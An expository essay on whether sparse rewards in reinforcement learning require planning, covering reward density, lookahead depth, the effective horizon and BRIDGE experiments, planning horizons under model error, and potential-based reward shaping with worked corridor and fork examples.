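# Do Sparse Rewards Require Planning? Reward Structure and Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning

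## Sparse rewards, planning and the claim that links them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and produces a reward, which is a number. In some tasks the reward is informative at almost every step. A walking robot, for example, can receive a reward proportional to the distance it has just covered. In other tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at nearly every step. A chess program has a sparse reward if it receives 1 for a win and nothing before the end of the game.

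Whether an agent must plan to do well under a sparse reward depends on what "plan" means, and researchers use the word in several ways. Planning seems necessary because the agent gets no sign along the way that it is on the right track.

### Basic definitions

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the number the agent receives when this happens. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

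A policy is a rule π that assigns an action π(s) to each state s. The definition doesn't restrict how the rule chooses the action. The rule can be a printed table with one row per state or a program that searches through millions of chess positions before each move.

Rewards arrive over time, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, fixes how much a delay costs. If an agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its discounted total is

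G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives one step later, and about 0.35 if it arrives on the eleventh step. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is usually called "myopic".

The value function gives the total that an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows policy π:

Vπ(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

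where E stands for the average over chance outcomes. The Q-function does the same for a state and a first action. The agent takes action a in state s, whatever π would have chosen there, and follows π afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[r + γVπ(s′)]

Here r is the reward for that first step and s′ is the state it leads to.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The values of an optimal policy, written V⋆, satisfy the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

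V⋆(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV⋆(s′)]

In words, the best total from a state is the largest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. An agent that already has the right values therefore needs to look only one step ahead, even when rewards are distant. An agent that has the optimal Q-function, Q⋆, need not look ahead at all, because the best action in any state is the one with the largest Q⋆ value.

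### Reward density

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) points out that many papers attribute a task's difficulty to sparse rewards, but few define sparsity. It treats an MDP as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are transitions. Most transitions carry the same base reward, typically zero. The reward density is the fraction of transitions with a reward above the base. A reward is sparse if its density is above zero and far below one.

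Their worked example is a grid of 25 tiles with one exit, on which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. The grid has 101 transitions. Only the three that lead into the exit give a reward, so the density is 3/101, or about 0.03.

Molinghen and Lenaerts acknowledge that they set no threshold below which a reward becomes sparse, so their definition can rank MDPs by sparsity but cannot classify them as sparse or dense. The definition also ignores penalties, because it counts only rewards above the base. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and zero elsewhere, with a discount factor below one. Its density is low but positive, so the reward is sparse. If the maze instead gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent gets out, every transition has the base reward, the density is exactly zero, and the reward no longer qualifies as sparse, although the shortest way out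 is optimal in both versions.

Density is a single figure for the whole graph, and it carries no information about where the paying transitions lie.

### Three meanings of "planning"

**Far-sighted behaviour** means choosing actions for rewards many steps away, however the agent arrives at the choice. A chess player who gives up a knight and wins fifteen moves later behaves far-sightedly, whether they calculated the sacrifice at length during the game or memorised it as part of an opening. An observer who knows the policy, the transition rule and the reward can tell whether behaviour is far-sighted without examining the agent's inner workings.

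In **decision-time planning**, an agent uses a model of its surroundings to simulate the results of its options before it acts, then scores the outcomes and picks the best. One common form is model predictive control, in which the agent simulates many sequences of actions, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero, a game-playing system that searches with a learned model, among the notable examples. The same paper distinguishes decision-time planning from background planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. A policy can therefore be produced by a great deal of planning and do none when it acts.

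Definitions of planning differ on whether the agent needs an explicit world model. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual definition in reinforcement learning requires an agent to consult such a model to predict and evaluate the consequences of its actions. The paper characterises planning very similarly but does not require the model to be explicit, so a neural network without a separate model could still count as planning if it did the equivalent computation internally.

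People who say that a task "needs planning" sometimes also mean **the search for the reward during training**. Molinghen and Lenaerts explain that if feedback comes only when the whole task is complete, the learner has little or no information about which way to adjust its policy. Researchers have tried to help by adding intermediate rewards, giving a bonus for novel states, and dividing the task into subgoals. None of these remedies requires the finished agent to simulate anything before it acts, and the search ends once training has produced a good policy.

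### The claim

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, link sparse rewards to foresight. They take an MDP, assign random rewards to some share of its states or transitions, leave the reward close to zero everywhere else, and pick a policy that is near-optimal for those rewards. They write that, in theory, policies likely to result from this procedure should be "far-sighted, or able to consider consequences far in the future". This is part of a larger method for scoring how goal-directed a policy is. They support the claim with preliminary experiments and what they call a loose argument, but do not say they have proved it.

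Xu and Rivera's notion of sparsity differs slightly from reward density. They draw the rewards from the range −1 to 1, so about half are penalties, which reward density does not count.

They cared about the link because they worried about advanced AI. Such a system could do great harm by pursuing an unintended goal, but only if it pursues goals at all, so they wanted a way to measure whether it does. They discuss the objection that a system that is goal-directed only over a short time could not affect the world in the ways people fear. If sparse rewards favour policies that aim at results far in the future, then evidence that a policy suits a sparse reward would also be evidence that the system can be described as pursuing distant goals. They also speculate that a capable system trained on a dense signal might not be goal-directed at all, and would then avoid these dangers.

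Sparsity also makes it more informative to say that a policy is optimal for some reward function. When every transition can have its own reward, one can construct a reward function to fit almost any behaviour, so we learn little from the fact that one exists. We learn more when a policy fits a reward function that specifies rewards for only a few transitions, because that function is a simpler description.

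The claim combines two ideas. "Far-sighted" can describe behaviour alone, while "able to consider consequences" seems to describe a process inside the agent. Elsewhere, Xu and Rivera write that a goal-directed policy would "likely internally need to select actions based on their consequences", which comes close to decision-time planning. Yet they also say their definition makes no assumptions about internal structure. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that a system counts as an agent to the extent that treating it as one describes its behaviour well. On that view, a policy could score highly however it computes its actions. There are therefore two inferences to examine, one from a sparse reward to far-sighted behaviour and the other from a sparse reward to decision-time planning. A very small example can show how they differ.

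### A corridor of ten cells

A corridor has ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. In cells 1 to 9 the agent can move left or right, though moving left from cell 1 leaves it in place. Entering cell 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other transition gives a reward of 0. Cells 1 to 9 have two transitions each, and one of these eighteen transitions gives a nonzero reward, so the reward density is 1/18, or about 0.06.

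The discount factor here is 0.9. The agent can collect the prize in one move from cell 9, so cell 9 has a value of 1. Cell 8 is one move further away, so its value by the Bellman equation is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cell 7 has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and in general cell k, up to cell 9, has a value of 0.9 to the power 9 − k. Cell 10 has a value of zero because the episode ends there.

| Cell | Moves to the prize | Value, which is also Q⋆ for "right" | Q⋆ for "left" | Next reward, right | Next reward, left |
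|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.478 | 0.387 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.531 | 0.430 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.590 | 0.478 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that counts only the next reward has no reason to prefer either action in cells 1 to 8, where both give zero reward. The actions' rewards differ only in cell 9. If the agent breaks ties at random, it takes 73 steps on average to reach the prize from cell 1, instead of nine. If it always breaks ties in favour of "left", it never reaches the prize.

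The rule "go right" is optimal in every cell. It uses no model of the corridor, no simulation, no values and no comparison of alternatives. The agent can follow it without observing which cell it is in.

Other agents would behave in the same way. One could store the Q-function and choose the action with the higher value in each cell. Another could plan at decision time. Starting from cell 1 with only a model of the corridor, it would simulate all 512 sequences of nine moves and find the one that reaches the prize. A sparse reward therefore does not imply decision-time planning, because the reward and the behaviour are the same in each case and we cannot tell from either whether the agent planned.

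The corridor is an easy case, but every finite MDP, whatever its reward, has at least one optimal policy that assigns a fixed action to each state. In principle, someone could write that policy out as a table. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table, so a program that searches before each move may be much more practical. This is a good argument for planning in large worlds, but it would apply just as well to a version of backgammon with a dense reward.

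A stronger argument for planning is that a fixed rule cannot adapt. If the prize moves to the left end of the corridor, "go right" will never reach it, whereas a planner with an accurate model of the new layout turns round at once. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes this quick adaptation as a key advantage of decision-time planning. However, the advantage comes from the change in the task, since the reward is equally sparse before and after the move.

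Finding the reward during training is a separate problem. An untrained agent that starts in cell 1 and moves at random takes 90 steps on average to reach the prize for the first time. If every move left instead sends the agent back to cell 1, the reward density is still 1/18, and the optimal values and the optimal rule, "go right", do not change. But the random agent now has to make nine correct moves in a row, which takes 1,022 steps on average. This makes learning much harder, but the finished policy needs no more planning than before.

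The inference to far-sighted behaviour survives the example. In a cell where both actions pay zero, the next reward drops out of the comparison between them:

Q⋆(s, right) − Q⋆(s, left) = γ[V⋆(cell to the right) − V⋆(cell to the left)]

In cell 5 the difference is 0.9 × (0.729 − 0.590), or about 0.125, and all of it comes from a prize five moves away. Without the prize, "right" would be no better than "left". The rule "go right" is far-sighted in its behaviour, since it loses nothing by ignoring the next reward and collects all of the distant one. It would not qualify if the term required the agent to represent its goal.

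Still, the equation shows only that the choice depends on later rewards, which may come as soon as the step after next. The corridor has a single reward function and reward density, but the prize is nine moves from cell 1 and one move from cell 9, where even the agent that counts only the next reward acts correctly. The foresight in an optimal policy depends on such distances, and measuring them requires other tools, such as the effective horizon, which combines the depth an agent must search with the number of random trials it needs to identify the best action.

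## How far ahead an agent must look

In the corridor, the prize is nine moves from cell 1. The lookahead depth is the number of moves an agent must search to find the right first move. It depends on both the distance to the prize and how the agent scores the states where its search stops.

### Scoring the end of a search

A search to depth n tries every sequence of n actions from the current state. It adds up the rewards along each sequence and then adds a score U for the state s′ in which the sequence ends:

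r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿU(s′)

The agent takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

If U is zero for every state, the agent ignores whatever lies beyond the search, and if all rewards within reach are also zero, every action looks the same. The search depth must therefore be at least the distance to the nearest reward, which is nine steps from cell 1 of the corridor and one step from cell 9. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines the "effective planning window" of a task as the smallest depth at which this kind of search always finds an optimal action.

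If U is instead the optimal value function V⋆, one step is always enough, as the Bellman equation implies.

A third way to score a state is to run random trials from it. The agent acts at random until the episode ends, repeats this many times and averages the total rewards. In cell 1 of the corridor, an agent that steps right and then moves at random collects a discounted reward of about 0.030 on average, against 0.024 if it steps left first. Stepping right scores higher, so a depth of one is enough if the agent runs enough trials to detect the difference.

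An agent with a depth of one in this sense searches one step exhaustively and samples the rest. It can still account for distant rewards when making its first choice, because the random trials run to the end of the episode.

In practice, the score often comes from a trained network and is less crude than zero but less exact than V⋆. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that adds up the rewards over a short search and scores the end with a learned Q-function, so that even a short plan takes account of distant events. In one control task, an agent that searched five steps ahead earned much more reward than one that searched a single step, and it triggered its safety override less often. Searching nine steps eventually worked as well as searching five. With a perfect Q-function, one step would have been enough. Extra steps can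 make up for errors in the score because they replace part of the estimate with rewards the agent computes directly.

### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built their theory around a simple learning algorithm called GORP, short for "greedy over random policy". It works in deterministic tasks, where the same actions from the same start always lead to the same states. Each episode lasts T steps, with A actions available at each step and no discounting. GORP has two settings, the search depth k and the number of trials m. At step i it proceeds as follows:

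1. It takes each possible sequence of k actions in turn and runs m episodes for it. In each episode it repeats the actions it has already fixed for steps 1 to i − 1, carries out the sequence, and acts at random until the episode ends.
2. It averages the rewards from step i onward over the m episodes, which gives the score of the sequence.
3. It finds the sequence with the highest score, fixes its first action as the permanent choice for step i, and discards the rest.
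4. It moves on to step i + 1.

GORP needs no model of its environment, because it can return to any point in an episode by replaying the same actions. At each of the T steps in an episode, it tries Aᵏ action sequences and runs m episodes of T steps for each sequence, so it takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total. It outputs a list of T actions, which an agent can follow without searching. The depth k therefore measures the work of finding the policy. An agent with a model could do the same work by simulation before each move, which would be planning at decision time.

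To say when a given depth is enough, Laidlaw and colleagues define a series of Q-functions. Q¹ is the Q-function of the random policy, which chooses every action with equal probability. Each later one comes from the one before it by a step of value iteration:

Qᵏ⁺¹(s, a) = R(s, a) + max Qᵏ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. In words, Qᵏ(s, a) is the average total for an agent that takes action a, makes the best possible choice of the next k − 1 actions, and then acts at random. A task is k-QVI-solvable (QVI stands for "Q-value iteration") if every policy that always picks an action with the highest Qᵏ value is optimal. The smallest such k is the lookahead depth when random trials score the end of the search.

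The number of trials an agent needs depends both on the depth and on how accurately it must estimate the scores to rank them. A few trials will separate two actions that score 0.5 and 0.1, but separating 0.5 from 0.499 takes very many. The k-gap, written Δₖ, is the smallest difference between the best and next-best Qᵏ values across all states and steps.

The effective horizon combines depth and trials in one number. For each k, let mₖ be the smallest number of trials that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Then

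H = the smallest value, over all k, of k + (log mₖ)/(log A)

The logarithm converts trials into an equivalent number of search steps. If there are four actions, multiplying the trials by four takes as much experience as searching one step deeper, so a depth of 2 with 64 (4³) trials gives 2 + 3 = 5. GORP with the best settings needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience. If H is much smaller than T, this is far below the worst case for a task of length T, which is about half of T × Aᵀ.

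In a follow-up, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, adapted the measure to tasks in which chance affects what happens next. They scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and replace the number of trials with the gap:

stochastic H = the smallest value, over all k for which the task is k-QVI-solvable, of k + (log 1/Δₖ²)/(log A)

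The square appears because detecting a difference between averages that is half as large takes about four times as many samples. This version is defined in terms of the task alone, without reference to GORP. For deterministic tasks, it is an upper bound on the original effective horizon, apart from smaller logarithmic terms.

### A combination lock

A lock that takes T entries in a row, with A options for each, has Aᵀ possible sequences. Only one sequence opens it and gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. It is hard to think of a sparser reward, so one might expect the lock to require the deepest lookahead.

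Measured by depth alone, the lock requires the least lookahead. A random policy opens it with probability 1/Aᵀ⁻¹ after a correct first entry and never after a wrong one, so the correct entry has the higher value under that policy. The same holds at every later step, which makes the lock 1-QVI-solvable.

The lock is hard to open because it takes so many trials. With two possible entries at each step and T = 20, the correct first entry has a value of 1/524,288 and the other has a value of zero. The learner needs about 363,000 trials of the correct first entry for an even chance of opening the lock at least once. It could instead search to the full depth of 20 and try each of the 1,048,576 sequences once. Either way, the effective horizon is about 20, the whole length of the episode.

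Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm, however it explores, there is some lock on which it needs about Aᵀ/2 episodes to have an even chance of success. This is because a failed attempt rules out one sequence and gives no information about the others. As in the corridor, though, the learned policy needs no lookahead.

The same reasoning applies to a broad class of sparse rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues define a goal MDP as a task in which the agent receives 1 for reaching a goal state and zero otherwise. They prove that every goal MDP is 1-QVI-solvable, because an action has positive value under the random policy exactly when it leaves the goal reachable, and any such action is optimal. The number of trials depends on p, the smallest probability that random play reaches the goal after such an action. The effective horizon is at most 1 + log(log(2T)/p)/(log A), so it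 is small where random play often succeeds and close to T in a lock.

This theorem assumes the reward is the same whenever the agent reaches the goal before the episode ends. Discounting can change the result. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two routes lead to the same goal. The safe route reaches it on the third move whatever the agent does, and is worth 0.81. The short route reaches it on the second move and is worth 0.9, but only if the agent makes the right choice between two options. Random play succeeds half the time on the short route, so a search of depth one values it at 0.45 and picks the safe route. The agent needs to search to depth two to find the better route, even though there is only one goal.

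### A fork with a side prize

The next example adds a second reward. At the start, an agent can stop and collect 0.3 or enter a branch. In the branch, it makes up to three binary choices in a row and earns 1 if it gets all three right. A wrong choice ends the episode with no reward. Without discounting, the best policy is to enter the branch and make the three right choices.

With random trials at the end of the search, a depth-one search has the agent enter and then make all three choices at random. It succeeds one time in eight, so entering scores 0.125. Stopping scores 0.3, so the agent mistakenly stops. At depth two, it makes the first of the three choices deliberately, and entering scores 0.25, still too low. At depth three, entering scores 0.5, more than the side prize. Extra trials cannot replace the missing depth, because they only bring the depth-one estimate closer to 0.125.

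Without the side prize, looking ahead to depth one is enough, because at that depth entering scores 1/8 and stopping scores zero. Depth one is also enough if the prize is cut to 0.1, because 1/8 (0.125) is still larger than 0.1.

The fork has eight transitions, two from the starting state and two from each of the three states in the branch. This gives the following comparison:

| | Side prize of 0.3 | Side prize of 0.1 | No side prize |
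|---|---|---|---|
| Reward density | 2/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| Depth needed, ends scored with zeros | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Depth needed, ends scored by random trials | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth needed, ends scored with optimal values | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With random trials, the version with the sparsest reward needs less lookahead than the version with a prize of 0.3. The two versions with a side prize have equal reward densities but need different depths of lookahead. The agent must look further ahead here because the rewards compete. Random play usually misses the larger reward, so a smaller one that is easy to collect scores higher.

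Even a small side prize can require a deep search if the path to the better reward is long. With twenty binary choices in the branch instead of three, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. A side prize of 0.00001 then requires a depth of five, and one of 0.3 requires a depth of twenty. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the required depth can be as large as the whole episode. Their agent can take a reward of 3/4 immediately or try for a reward of 1 at the end of a single sequence of T actions. In any search shorter than T, the long sequence scores at most 1/2.

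*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates the same kind of mistake with a mountain race. A runner can take a forest path, where every route leads slowly to the finish and earns a reward with probability 3/4. The other path, along a ridge, leads quickly to the finish and a certain reward if the runner turns the right way at a junction, and into a chasm otherwise. If the runner chooses at random at the junction, the ridge has an expected reward of 1/2, so the forest looks better. A runner who expects to choose well there should take the ridge. Karwowski and Douglas attribute the error to picking the action that would be best if the original random policy made the later choices, when the agent should assume that the improved policy will make them.

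The lookahead depth an agent needs therefore also depends on the policy used in the trials. If the agent in the fork already makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, entering scores 0.9³, or about 0.73, at depth one. This is more than the side prize of 0.3, so the agent no longer needs a depth of three. As this policy improves, its scores approach the optimal values, and with those values one step of lookahead is always enough.

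### Rare penalties

A reward function can also be zero almost everywhere and negative in a few places. Suppose that a few transitions give a reward of −1 and end the episode, and that all others give zero. The agent that considers only the next reward failed in most of the corridor, but it is optimal here if every state has at least one action without a penalty, because it always chooses such an action.

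The exception is a state from which the agent cannot escape the penalty. For example, an agent that steps onto a trapdoor receives no penalty at first, but it then slides down a chute for three moves, whatever it does, and receives the penalty on the third. A search that assigns zero value to the states where it stops must look four moves ahead to detect the penalty before the agent steps on.

An agent can detect the trapdoor at depth one by using random trials. Every trial that begins by stepping onto the trapdoor ends in the penalty, so that action scores −1. Any action that leaves a way out scores higher, because random play will sometimes find it. This mirrors the result for goal MDPs and has the same limitation. If only one action sequence in a million avoids the penalty, random trials will rarely find it, as in a combination lock.

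A penalty that comes before a reward can increase the depth an agent needs. Suppose the fork has no side prize, entering the branch carries a penalty of 0.2, and stopping is worth zero. At depth one, entering scores 0.125 − 0.2 = −0.075, so the agent stays out. At depth two, entering scores 0.05, so the agent goes in. The penalty raises the required depth from one to two, but the reward density stays at 1/8 because it doesn't include penalties.

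Xu and Rivera claim that sparse rewards favour far-sighted policies. About half of the nonzero rewards in their procedure are penalties, and an agent can avoid many isolated penalties by checking only the next reward. A policy that is optimal for such a reward function may therefore get part of its score from behaviour that isn't far-sighted.

### Dense rewards and delayed rewards

Dense rewards can make the effective horizon very small. Laidlaw and colleagues consider a task in which each optimal action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns nothing. The random policy's value for a correct first action is between 1 and 2, so it exceeds the value for a wrong one by at least 1. The learner can detect this gap with few trials. The effective horizon is roughly 1 + (log T)/(log A), plus smaller terms. With two actions and T = 64, the main part is 7, compared with about 64 for a lock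 of the same length. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in a function of the state to the reward. It can turn a task like the lock into one with dense rewards like these without changing the optimal policies.

They then delay all of these rewards until the last step, so the agent receives the whole sum at once when the episode ends. A search that assigns zero value to the states where it stops must now look all T steps ahead. But the effective horizon stays as small as before, because the delay doesn't change any episode's total reward. The random policy's Q-function is therefore the same, and a correct first action still raises the average final sum in random trials.

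Like the delayed task, the lock gives its reward only at the end, but it gives nothing for a partly correct sequence, while the delayed task gives more reward for each correct action. A long wait for the reward is therefore much less of an obstacle than a reward that depends on getting every action right. The result also requires that the dense rewards go to optimal actions. The side prize in the fork adds a reward for the wrong action, which makes the task harder.

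### The BRIDGE experiments

Hand-built examples can't show how common a property is, so Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic MDPs taken from widely used reinforcement learning benchmarks. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. A program visited every reachable state of each task, up to tens of millions per task, and recorded all transitions and rewards. The researchers could then use these records to calculate the random policy's Q-function exactly.

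They also trained two standard deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each task. PPO adjusts a policy directly in small steps, while DQN learns a Q-function. Both start by exploring more or less at random. The table compares PPO's success with whether each task is 1-QVI-solvable, meaning that choosing actions greedily from the random policy's Q-function is optimal.

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not | Total |
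|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice is optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| Greedy choice is not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can play perfectly by always taking the action that would be best if it acted at random afterwards. PPO solved 77% of these tasks and 29% of the others, or 15 tasks. In those 15, looking a few more steps ahead was enough.

The property alone would have correctly predicted PPO's success or failure in 116 of the 155 tasks, or 75%. The effective horizon, which also counts the trials, predicted 86% correctly with the best cut-off. This improvement would make sense if some of PPO's 24 failures resemble the lock, where the depth is one but hundreds of thousands of trials are needed. Among the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual training time was 0.81 for the effective horizon and 0.69 for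 the planning window, which assigns a value of zero at the end of the search. The effective horizon was shorter than the planning window in 82% of the tasks.

In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved this task in fewer than 1.5 million steps of experience, while the worst case for a task of that length is more than 10²⁵ steps.

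The two-thirds figure has several limitations. All 33 MiniGrid tasks are goal MDPs, so the theorem already guarantees they are 1-QVI-solvable. Without them, the count falls to 71 of 122, or 58%. The researchers also had to shorten the games to between 10 and 200 decisions to keep the tables manageable, and they left out versions with more than 100 million states. In most of the Atari games the agent makes two decisions per second, so a version with ten decisions covers five seconds of play. Shortening the games removes many of the long-delayed rewards that might have required deeper lookahead. Several versions of the same game, cut at different lengths, also count as separate tasks.

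Full-length games are too large for such tables, so the researchers could only compare the algorithms' scores on them. Across seven Atari games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two and at least one of them in three more. The researchers acknowledge that the effective horizon does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar states.

### Tasks with chance, and later tests

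GORP depends on returning to exactly the same state, which is often impossible in a stochastic environment. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced it with SQIRL, short for "shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning". For each timestep, SQIRL collects episodes in which it follows the policy learned so far up to that point and then acts at random. It trains a neural network on these episodes to estimate the random policy's Q-function, which is the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. It then applies k − 1 steps of value iteration, again by training a network on the episodes, and sets the policy for that timestep to choose the action with the highest estimated value. Because the network can estimate values for states that weren't in its training data, SQIRL doesn't need to visit any state twice.

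In the "sticky actions" versions of the BRIDGE tasks, the environment repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 25%. More than half of these tasks were approximately 1-QVI-solvable, meaning that acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed.

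SQIRL never looked more than five steps ahead in these experiments, so its results suggest that shallow lookahead explains much of what PPO and DQN achieve. However, the researchers searched separately for the depth and number of trials that worked on each task. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding other algorithms and do not claim that it is as practical as those algorithms. PPO and DQN tend to succeed where shallow lookahead would, but this correlation does not establish that they succeed for that reason.

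After these two 2023 studies, Karwowski and Douglas took a different approach to the idea. They define "incoherence" as the mismatch between a policy's choices and the choices that would be best given the returns that policy would go on to earn. The runner in the mountain race who avoids the ridge has an incoherent policy, because the runner underrates their own later choice at the junction. Karwowski and Douglas generated 140 small random MDPs with 4 to 122 states and built a policy for each by conditioning random play on success. The policy's incoherence had a correlation of 0.395 (95% confidence interval 0.245 to 0.526) with how often the greedy action under the random policy's Q-function differs from the optimal action. Its correlation with an estimate of the effective horizon was 0.244 (interval 0.082 to 0.394).

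Karwowski and Douglas see their framework as a theoretical justification for the effective horizon. The correlations have the sign they predicted, but they are weak, and the second is barely more than suggestive. They did not train PPO, DQN or any other deep learning system, so their experiment tests a link between two mathematical measures and does not replicate the BRIDGE results.

### When a shorter horizon is better

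So far, looking further ahead has taken more time but has never led to a worse decision, provided the agent's model is accurate. If the model is wrong, a longer plan can do worse than a shorter one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

The discount factor can control how far ahead an agent plans. An agent that plans with a factor γ has an effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This differs from the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues, which measures depth and trials. *POMRL* (2022) defines planning loss as the difference in real-environment return between the truly optimal policy and a policy that is optimal for the estimated model under a planning discount factor. That factor may be lower than the one used to judge the result. The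 best planning horizon is the one with the smallest loss.

The fork shows why the best lookahead can be short. Suppose the agent's model identifies the right option in each of the three choices with probability q, independently. An agent that trusts its model and plans without discounting always enters the branch and earns q³ on average. With q = 0.6, this is about 0.22, less than the 0.3 it would get by stopping. With q = 0.9, it is about 0.73, so entering is better.

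Suppose the agent plans with a discount factor γ. The reward in the branch arrives three steps after the side prize would, so the agent multiplies it by γ³ when comparing the two, and enters the branch only if γ is above about 0.67. Measured by undiscounted reward, an agent with the poor model does better with γ below this threshold, and an agent with the good model does better with γ above it.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is more general. An agent with a short horizon ignores rewards beyond it, and the resulting loss shrinks as the horizon grows. But an agent with a long horizon has more candidate policies, any of which might look best because of chance errors in the model.

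Later work also found that shorter plans work better when the model is poor. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the problem as the planner overfitting to noise in its data. In its experiments on random MDPs, the planner estimated a model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories of random behaviour. Intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best factor rose with the amount of data. *POMRL* reports the same trend with 5 to 50 samples per task.

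*On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) describes choosing a horizon as a trade-off between bias and variance. It also cites a proof by Grand-Clément and Petrik that there is a planning horizon beyond which looking further ahead cannot improve the policy. In the fork with an accurate model, that horizon is about three steps, since 1/(1 − 0.67) is roughly 3.

*HaM-World* (2026) presents an agent that learns a model of its surroundings, uses it to plan a short sequence of actions, and plans again after every real observation. The paper tests trained agents on four control tasks, changing only the length of the plan. The best length for each task was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the agent still did better than at its standard setting of 6 in Cartpole, where it balances a pole on a cart, but its returns fell by 8.8% to 85.8% in the other three tasks. The longer plans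 also took three to five times as much computation. A longer plan covers more of the future, but each simulated step adds to the model's error.

Model errors are especially troublesome when the only reward is far away. If an agent's model is reliable for only six moves and the reward is nine moves away, a search that assigns zero value to the states where it stops will either miss the reward or rely on predictions that are probably wrong. The agent can still choose well with a short search if it has learned from experience which of the states six moves away are closer to the reward.

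## Reward density, shaping and the difficulty of learning

A designer can add extra rewards along the way to indicate which states are closer to the main reward, so the agent does not have to learn this from experience. This is called reward shaping. It can make a sparse reward dense without changing which behaviour is optimal, so sparsity is a property of the reward function, not of the behaviour it favours.

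### Shaping that keeps the optimal policy

Careless shaping changes the task. Suppose the designer of the ten-cell corridor adds a bonus of 0.3 for every move to the right. An agent in cell 9 can enter cell 10 and collect 1.3, or it can step back to cell 8, return to cell 9 for the bonus, and repeat this forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth 0.27/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.42, so the optimal agent never enters cell 10.

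Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, as Klassen recounts in his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides present, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward with

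R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

An agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that bonus when it goes back. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024), so the agent earns no net bonus by going in circles.

The proof that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged takes a few lines. It starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-function:

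Q⋆(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′)]

Subtract φ(s) from both sides. Then add γφ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again:

Q⋆(s, a) − φ(s) = E[R + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max (Q⋆(s′, a′) − φ(s′))]

The first three terms inside the brackets are the shaped reward R′, so the function Q⋆(s, a) − φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With a discount factor below one, that equation has only one solution, so this function is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, φ(s), so the best action does not change.

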